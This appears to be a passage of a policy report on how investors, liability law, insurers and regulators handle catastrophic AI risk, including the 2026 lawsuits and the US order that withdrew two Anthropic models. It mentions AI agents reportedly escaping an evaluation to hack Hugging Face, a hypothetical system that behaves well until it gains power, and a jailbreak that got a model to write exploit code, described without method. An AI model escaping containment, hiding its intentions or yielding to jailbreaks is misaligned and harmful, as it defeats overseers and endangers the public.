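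Businesses employ specialists and have more to lose than consumers, but they may not choose AI more carefully. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American firms, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk.

An open-weight model may be safe for the firm that chooses it. A company that runs the model on its own computers can keep its data in-house, and the developer can't change the model without warning. But the developer also can't recall the model or cut off someone who uses it to plan an attack. A firm that wants software to answer customers' emails has no reason to pay more for a model whose developer can do these things. Its purchases may still help fund the next open-weight model, or at least encourage the developer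 to release one.

Businesses that buy AI also seem to give investors less warning about it than those that make it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared incidents in which AI caused harm with companies' earlier disclosures to American investors. Companies that had supplied the system had already disclosed that type of risk in 58 per cent of cases, compared with 24 per cent for companies that had only used someone else's system. Some buyers may think a general warning about defective products is enough, although an AI supplier can change a system's behaviour without telling them.

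### What investors notice

Investors could restrain a developer if they thought an accident would lose them money, even if its customers still liked it. Researchers look for this with event studies, which compare the change in a company's share price after a piece of news with the change expected from the wider market's movements. If a share falls by 3 per cent on a day when the market alone would have taken it down by 1 per cent, the other 2 percentage points are the "abnormal" loss. Researchers add up such losses over several days.

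*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' value. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) puts the average short-term loss at 21 per cent, but it covers only five American firms, so one very bad week at one firm could account for much of the result. The firms with AI incidents also had weaker cash flows and a higher risk of bankruptcy than other firms, and investors may also have been reacting to those problems. Even studies of cyberattacks, which cover far more cases, have reached conflicting results on whether share prices fall on average.

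We can learn little from this about the developers that people worry about most. OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face, has no publicly traded shares that could fall. Outsiders see its value only in occasional funding rounds, when investors are also weighing months of new products, sales and forecasts. Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of a safety incident on such a round, and doing so would be hard.

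Companies' warnings to their shareholders give a better idea of which harms investors care about. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents with companies' filings from before and after each incident. In November 2024, for example, Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet mentioned that type of risk in its filings both before and after. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent, but Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in either filing.

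Across all the incidents, companies disclosed the type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, which include false answers, unreliable performance and security holes. They did so for 2 per cent of harms to society, meaning damage to public information, democracy or the distribution of power. Disclosure has improved quickly in most areas since ChatGPT came out. Companies' filings omitted the type of risk for 68 per cent of all incidents in 2022 and only 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. But for harms to society, they omitted it for 99 per cent of incidents before 2024 and have omitted it for 96 per cent since.

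Allmendinger and colleagues observed what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost, so some of the harms missing from the disclosures may have been expensive. They favor the explanation that nobody could make the companies pay for those harms. If they are right, the gap is worrying, because the missing harms include the concentration of power. That could end in a permanent dictatorship, and a company that helped to build one might be very profitable for its investors.

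Disclosing a hidden danger sometimes gives a company a reason to reduce it. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. After an independent audit publicized differences in AI systems' error rates between groups of people, the developers narrowed those differences. In both cases, though, the disclosures covered injuries or errors that had already occurred and could be counted.

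### Why demand can miss the largest danger

Customers are good at finding faults that recur. If a chatbot makes a particular mistake once in 100,000 conversations and has ten million conversations a day, about a hundred people will encounter it every day. Some will complain, and the company can fix it. A system that behaved well until it gained power would produce no such complaints, and customers might even trust it with more because it had been reliable.

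Telling customers about the danger wouldn't be enough to change what they buy, because each customer's choice barely affects the risk. Suppose 100 million people subscribe to AI services, and each would pay $10 million to avoid certain death. Suppose also that an expensive precaution would cut the risk of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point if every developer adopted it. That would be worth $10,000 to each subscriber, so they could all want the precaution even if it added $50 to every subscription. But one subscriber who switches to a careful developer moves only a hundred-millionth of the industry's business. If the risk falls in proportion, the switch is worth a hundredth of a cent to that subscriber and costs $50.

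People are not that calculating, as the users who left ChatGPT showed. But enough of them would have to keep paying the extra $50 every year, even without a scandal, and a careless developer could still stay in business by selling to the rest. Very large buyers have more influence, because one contract can change what a developer does. A government could refuse to buy from any company that hadn't shown that its most powerful systems were under control. In February 2026 the Pentagon instead used its buying power to oppose limits, and Anthropic lost a contract for insisting on them.

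## Can lawsuits and insurers put a price on catastrophe?

Liability law lets people who never bought a product make its manufacturer pay for harming them, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to be careful. The pedestrian dragged along the street by Cruise's car, for example, could sue even though she wasn't a customer. Suppose a company's software has a 1 per cent chance each year of doing $100 million of damage to strangers. If the company expects to pay for the damage, this risk costs it an average of $1 million a year. It will buy any precaution that reduces that figure by more than the precaution costs, and the government doesn't need to know which precautions those are.

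In many American cases the victim has to prove negligence, meaning that the company took less care than it reasonably should have. Under strict liability the company pays even if it was careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews the economic research and finds that liability matters more when the victims are outsiders than when they are customers, because a company that hurts its customers also loses business. So liability should help most where customer demand for safety is weakest.

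### Damage that no company could pay for

Now suppose that a developer's systems have a 1 per cent chance each year of doing $10 trillion of damage. That is a plausible size for a catastrophe, since Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A precaution costing $20 billion a year would cut the chance to 0.5 per cent. Each year it would save society, on average,

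0.005 × $10 trillion = $50 billion,

which is well worth the price. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than $500 billion, whatever a court orders. Its own expected saving is

0.005 × $500 billion = $2.5 billion,

so it declines. This is the judgment-proof problem, the weak deterrence of a party that could never pay for all the damage it might do. The company would need to have $4 trillion at stake before the precaution paid for itself.

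The company would get its money back if the $20 billion were a single payment and the protection lasted more than about eight years. Trout also mentions that a court can't take money already spent on safety, which makes safety slightly cheaper for a company that might go bankrupt. In this example, that effect is worth only about $0.1 billion a year.

Real developers are now larger than the one in the example. O'Brien (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was worth $965 billion, which would raise its expected saving to $4.8 billion. Even that figure is too high, because a company's shares would collapse after it caused a catastrophe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's money on hand in October at $131 billion, and the company had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing.

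Liability still works for smaller disasters. Trout asked whether developers could pay $20 billion, which is about the most any one company can insure commercially. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Trout thought most start-ups would go bankrupt, though Anthropic might be able to raise the money. Anthropic now has more than six times that much. A company like this has good reason to prevent a $20 billion accident, but not much more reason to prevent one 500 times as large.

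There is also evidence that the limit on what companies can lose affects how they behave. Trout cites Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas producers in Texas, where small operators could once avoid paying for pollution by going bankrupt. When the state tightened its insurance requirements, their environmental record improved.

Levine (2025) observes in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* that if AI wipes out humanity, nobody will be left to sue, so liability for extinction gives developers no reason to be careful beyond their own fear of dying.

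Trout answers that some catastrophes short of extinction probably share causes with extinction, so preventing them should also help prevent extinction. This is reasonable for a fault such as poor containment of AI systems during testing, but less convincing for a danger that arises only once systems are much more capable. It also assumes that liability can prevent the smaller catastrophes.

### Charging for the danger in advance

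One way round the problem is to make developers pay while they still can. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond what the victim lost, when a small accident reveals that a developer was taking an uninsurable risk.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and does $10 million of damage, and the court decides that it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage instead. If that had happened, a developer worth $500 billion would have left $9.5 trillion unpaid. The court would therefore add one thousandth of that shortfall, $9.5 billion, to the bill for the small accident. A developer that expected such bills would take into account even the damage it could not pay for when deciding how much risk to take.

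The main objection is that nobody knows how to estimate the probability, which the example puts at 1 in 1,000. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000, the right award would be $95 million, and expert witnesses could easily disagree by that factor of 100. The award in the example is also 950 times the actual damage, and in 2003 the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution would allow few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation. Developers might also look less hard for near misses if each one they documented could cost them billions. And a system that behaved well until nobody could stop it would produce no near misses to sue over.

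Friedman would make the other frontier developers pay whatever damages the company responsible for the harm could not. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by factors such as its computing power and AI revenue. Companies would then have reason to watch one another, share safety tools and agree on common standards. In the $10 trillion example, four companies worth $500 billion each would together gain $10 billion a year from the precaution. That is still less than the precaution would cost, but eight such companies would together gain $20 billion a year.

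Making rivals pay for a reckless company's mistakes could make that company even less careful. Friedman therefore prefers to make rivals pay only after the responsible company has spent everything it has, so that it loses as much as it would today. The rivals would cover only the remaining damages, which the public now bears. But Friedman concedes that the scheme is useless if courts seldom find developers liable. Collecting from a foreign developer would also be hard, and a careful American company could end up paying for an accident it had no power to prevent.

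Governments could also require every frontier developer to buy insurance. If an insurer could cover the full $10 trillion, a fair premium would be $100 billion a year without the precaution and $50 billion with it, so the developer would spend $20 billion on the precaution to save $50 billion in premiums. But no insurer could cover that much. By Trout's figures, all American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion to spare across all the risks they cover. With a $20 billion policy, the precaution would lower the fair premium by only $100 million. Trout therefore expects insurance to fix the judgment-proof problem for small developers but to do little about it for the largest ones.

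Trout separately proposes that the government charge developers a premium for risks that no insurer can cover, as if it were their insurer of last resort. For extinction, this would be a tax on danger rather than insurance, since nobody would be left to file a claim. The tax would work even though no court would exist after extinction to award damages, and the money could pay for safety research. But officials would have to set the rate without any past losses to base it on, while the companies paying it lobbied for a lower one.

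### Insurers as private regulators

The case for compulsory insurance therefore rests mostly on what insurers do besides charging premiums. A post from LawAI, a research institute, points out that insurers who have sold a policy gain from every accident their customer avoids. They may inspect the premises, insist on precautions or refuse to renew. They can also gain from safety measures that no customer would pay for alone. Making one house fire-resistant protects its neighbours too, so the owner receives only part of the benefit. An insurer covering the whole neighbourhood, LawAI notes, receives much more of it. American car insurers set up a research institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes, which no individual driver would have done.

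Insurance can also make people careless, because somebody else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout's 2025 paper examines when insurers' vigilance outweighs it. Insurance reduces harm overall only if policyholders are already less careful than they should be, for reasons that insurers can address. Trout finds the most scope for this in rare, large accidents that hurt outsiders, because companies' own customers don't punish them for such accidents and managers tend to be overconfident about the risk. How much insurers then achieve depends on the type of policyholder, risk and insurer, and on how the market works. For example, competing insurers may charge too little to win business, and they have little reason to pay for safety research that their rivals can use.

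Trout's favourite example is American nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act, plant operators must carry insurance, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, all the operators contribute, up to about $16 billion in total. Trout (2024) explains in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that accidents were too rare for insurers to set premiums from past claims, so they modelled how a reactor might fail and sent specialist engineers to inspect the plants. The insurers also pooled their money in a single body, American Nuclear Insurers, so none of them could win customers by being lenient.

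Operators also formed a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Members had to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own inspection body. When one company ignored its warnings, INPO took those warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

Trout wants a similar system for AI. Developers alone would be liable, whether or not they were at fault, for events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law would cap their liability and require them to carry insurance. Trout argues that a cap much above $200 billion would probably make developers do less rather than take more care. No AI start-up was worth that much in 2024, but Anthropic is now worth nearly five times as much, so the same cap would protect it from losses it could otherwise be made to bear.

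Nuclear power is an encouraging precedent, but insurers weren't solely responsible for its safety. Federal regulators licensed and inspected the same plants, and the industry founded INPO only after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Trout acknowledges that a constant threat of regulation and the fear of losing public trust helped make self-regulation work. Inspectors could also get to know a reactor over decades, whereas AI developers replace their best models every few months.

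Trout argued in 2025 that insurers could do a lot of good in frontier AI, but wouldn't without a legal mandate. Developers invest too little in safety research because their rivals also benefit from it, and one company's disaster could ruin the whole industry's reputation. The most successful developers may also be the ones that most underestimate the danger, since optimists move faster. A yearly premium would force them to pay for the risk they underestimate. Trout recommends a narrow mandate that covers only catastrophic accidents at a few major developers, preferably through one specialised mutual insurer. The mandate would rule out "pure captives", which are insurers owned by the one company they insure. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would presumably welcome such a law but did not fund the research.

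Insurers are judgment-proof too, because an insurer with a $20 billion limit loses $20 billion whether the accident costs $20 billion or $10 trillion. It has a financial reason to prevent large accidents but no extra reason to prevent the very largest, though its inspectors might still find faults that could cause either. And if insurance were compulsory, refusing to sell a developer a policy would amount to shutting it down, a power that most people would expect a public regulator to hold.

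### What insurers did in 2026

Many insurers prepared to stop covering AI instead of inspecting AI companies. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that insurers can add to business liability policies. The broadest excludes injuries, property damage and wrongs such as defamation that arise from generative AI. Another excludes only wrongs such as defamation, and the third applies to injuries and damage caused by a company's products or completed work. According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage. Regulators approved more than 80 per cent of the requests, and exclusions began to take effect in January. An industry newsletter, P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence,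 reports that W. R. Berkley wrote a still wider clause for policies that protect directors and professionals, which excludes any claim arising from anybody's use or development of AI.

Insurers that have permission to exclude AI may not use it. AIG had also sought exclusions, but in November 2025 Futurism quoted a spokesperson as saying the company had "no plans to implement them at this time". Meanwhile, start-ups have begun selling the cover that large insurers don't want to offer.

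*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), published by the think tank CSIS in September, calls this retreat "regulating by withdrawal". Allen wants government to help build a proper AI insurance market to speed up adoption. Someone worried about catastrophe may not mind slower adoption, and a business that has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes may choose the chatbot more carefully. But when an insurer withdraws, the business also loses an outside expert with a reason to check its work. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that insurers should instead make good risk management a condition of full cover.

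Either way, these exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, and they concern ordinary accidents. Insurance barely covered catastrophes even before them. Trout found in 2025 that existing policies almost certainly excluded warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure.

Anthropic described the same gap from a developer's side in the prospectus for its stock market flotation, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports its warning that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident. Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026) quotes Anthropic as adding that its current policies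 "may not provide sufficient coverage". Sellers's *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026) reports that it has also promised some business partners compensation with no upper limit.

Anthropic's prospectus includes more than 90 pages of risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls them the wildest ever to appear in such a document. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down. Both can be right, because prospectuses seldom mention the end of humanity, and Anthropic's leaders have described the danger more bluntly elsewhere. Companies write these warnings partly to protect themselves, since shareholders will find it harder to sue over a danger they were told about, but the warnings do nothing to compensate anyone else.

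Anthropic has more freedom than the company in the worked example because it is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity, so they could lawfully buy the $20 billion precaution even though shareholders would lose money. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so the people at risk can't make the directors buy it.

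### The lawsuits so far

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

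State suits over misleading claims to consumers typically seek fines and court orders to change how a company sells or runs its product. Such an order could make ChatGPT respond better to a suicidal teenager. It would do little to stop a model from escaping during testing or helping someone design a pathogen, unless the judge required OpenAI to improve its safety testing more generally. The suits may still help by forcing OpenAI to hand over internal documents about what it knew.

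California's suit bears more directly on catastrophe. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). If California wins, developers will have reason to expect liability for what their unreleased systems do, and a court could order better containment, which would also make a more dangerous escape less likely.

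Only one of these suits is directly about catastrophic risk. Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed it in San Francisco on 12 November against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

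In early December all three cases were less than two months old, and none was close to trial. The best-known claim to have produced a large payment was about copyright. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books, and a court gave final approval in July 2026. Insurance didn't cover all of it, and Semafor reported that some would come from Anthropic's own funds. At the time of the agreement, $1.5 billion was more than three months of the company's revenue. A year later, it was about eight days of revenue. A penalty that would frighten a developer today may likewise matter little to it by the time a case ends.

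The nonprofits avoid the judgment-proof problem by asking the court to stop the danger rather than award damages. A judge can order a company to stop whether or not it could pay for the damage. But the nonprofits will have to persuade the judge to act on a harm that has not happened and that experts dispute. Private plaintiffs who use California's unfair competition law must also show that they have already lost money or property, which is difficult when the complaint is about a future catastrophe. The case may also discourage candour, since executives can see that lawyers will quote their warnings against them. Even if the nonprofits won everything they asked for, the order would bind only five companies, and developers in China could continue.

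## Does regulation arrive in time and reach the most dangerous systems?

A regulator can stop a dangerous product before it hurts anyone, but legislatures have often granted that power only after people died. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, which killed about a hundred people. The next year Congress required companies to give the government evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Sales could begin if officials didn't object within a limited time.

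Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. It caused severe malformations in roughly 10,000 babies worldwide before its German manufacturer withdrew it in late 1961. American senators had been weakening a drug reform bill when the news reached the public. In October 1962 Congress passed a strong version that required companies to prove their drugs worked and to wait for the Food and Drug Administration's approval before selling them.

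The United States escaped most of the harm from thalidomide because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, used a 1938 law to keep asking for better evidence. Congress had passed that law in response to drug deaths in 1937.

### What the law requires now

In Europe and the United States, four laws deal directly with catastrophic risk from the most capable AI models. Two of them, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, are already in force.

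The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations poses such risk, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold. Developers must test these models, partly by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. In 2025, most leading Western developers signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply, though Meta refused.

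The United States has no equivalent federal law, so states have written their own. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls California's SB 53 the first such law in the country. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it will be the first state law to make large developers pay for a yearly independent audit.

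The three state laws share a template, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as a de facto national standard. They cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the European threshold, and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they will identify and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

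The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The harm must result from the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading control. Such events could also kill millions, so the laws at least address the right dangers.

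| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
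| Start | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for ownership filings; January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Power to withdraw a dangerous model | Yes | No | No | No |

The last row matters most for an irreversible catastrophe. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses, which could mean $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. The state laws mainly require developers to disclose what they are doing. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that rule.

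Requiring a company to follow its own framework constrains it only loosely, because the company writes the framework and can rewrite it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer that makes a major change has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A promise to pause, like the one Anthropic dropped in February, would bind a company only until it removed the promise from its framework. The Illinois auditors will check whether a company complied with the law and followed its framework, but not whether the framework was good enough to prevent a catastrophe.

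Illinois forbids large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers matters such as the company's addresses and owners, not the model's safety. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

California and New York both reduced the maximum fines in their AI bills. California cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the state's legislature. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's legislators cut the maximum fines for both first and later violations to a tenth of the original amounts. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1 million every eight minutes. SB 1047 would have capped the fine for a first violation at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's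 SB 53*. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximum would have been $100 million.

Disclosure can still help. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, and a company that ignores its own published plan is easier to sue. All three states also require large developers to send officials confidential summaries of the risks from models that they use internally and customers never see. But California requires companies to report some kinds of incident only if they cause actual harm, which leaves out near misses.

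The threshold will also go out of date. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a dangerous model could be trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and escape these laws. California requires its technology department to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature would still have to adopt them.

Enforcement has barely begun. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers four months ago, and the New York and Illinois laws are not yet enforceable.

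### How far the technology moved while Europe legislated

The AI Act took five years and three months to go from proposal to the first possible fine for a general-purpose model.

| Date | The AI Act | Leading models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the law | GPT-3, released the year before, writes fluent text but makes things up |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on its contents | ChatGPT is a year old, and GPT-4 passes many professional exams |
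| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | OpenAI is about to release o1, which works through problems step by step before answering |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for new general-purpose models | OpenAI releases GPT-5 in the same week |
| August 2026 | The Commission can impose fines | OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face the month before |
| August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply | Developers will probably have retired many of those models |

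The original proposal for the EU's AI Act had no special rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those rules during the negotiations. If they had passed the first draft quickly, Europe would have had a law sooner, but it would have missed the systems that now cause the most concern.

The EU AI Act influenced companies sooner than its enforcement dates suggest, because they began preparing before the Commission could fine them. Its broad duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies just as well to agents that nobody was selling in 2021, when the Act was proposed. Such a duty stays useful longer than a threshold set at a fixed amount of computation, but officials must decide how much testing is enough for each new model while the next one is already in training. The Act also exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes, so even perfect enforcement would leave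 a large gap.

### The order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, off the market without using any AI safety law. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners who defend computer systems.

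Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. It barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone, three days after their release.

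Lutnick's stated reason was a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

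The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own older and smaller Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is right, the order removed a product from the market without removing the capability that had alarmed officials.

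The government relaxed the order on 26 June, when Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos, and lifted it completely on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to future models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) notes that it wasn't clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

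Even critics who accepted that a government might need to stop a model objected to the process. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that Commerce published no criteria, gave no notice and relied on a third party's claim. Six days after the order, four members of Congress from both parties asked for the evidence behind it (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive.

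The suspicion of favouritism was hard to dispel because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over the company's refusal to let its models be used for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar hacking abilities, and that the defence secretary celebrated the order.

The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Export law lets Commerce control technology that leaves the country or that someone reveals to a foreigner. But a person who uses Fable sends a question and gets an answer, while the model stays on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions in which Commerce had treated remote use of software as outside export controls. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote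 access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from particular countries, yet the order covered every foreign national. One of Anthropic's customers sued but dropped the case once access returned, so the court never ruled on the question.

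The order came quickly but was a poor match for the danger, because it controlled who could use a model and not how Anthropic trained or tested it. An export ban on a finished product would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face the following month, which came from an evaluation inside OpenAI. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that open-weight models have so far avoided export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication. Export controls therefore work best on models that their developers could already shut off themselves.

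The order may have changed how other companies behave. An executive order of 2 June had let developers voluntarily show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't take part. No one has reported that OpenAI received such a letter, but on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Threats can make a voluntary scheme work, but only while officials want to use them, and a future administration may not.

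Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a process that Congress sets out in law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) similarly argues that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no option but to send private letters to individual companies.

### What Congress might do

None of the federal proposals was law in early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main ones. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

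Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so its effect would depend heavily on how willing the regulator was to step in. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and they would have to show that it was safe enough. American drug law has worked in a similar way since 1962. But a rule about release, like the export order, can come too late for a model that is dangerous during testing.

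The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies and making developers liable when their models caused unintended harm to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which could slow development before anyone had a dangerous model to release. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

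Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much more drastic measure in September, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the ban would cover systems that already exist. The bill's supporters might reply that this is why it bans precursors, since a ban that took effect only once superintelligence existed would be useless.

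### Should governments restrict models or prepare for them?

Thompson thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because its dangers can surprise even its developers. He argues that this justifies "extraordinary" regulation to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan reply, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that governments would do better to invest in resilience.

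They define an extraordinary intervention by three features. It restricts people because of harms that haven't happened yet, it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. An intervention can have these features to different degrees, and the more it has them, the stronger the case for it must be.

The June order had all three features. It came before any known attack using the jailbreak, it burdened Anthropic and its customers instead of hackers, and it came in a private letter. The MONITOR Act would have the first two features, but Congress would have debated and passed it. Someone who objects mainly to arbitrary power could therefore oppose the order and support the bill, which is roughly Anthropic's position.

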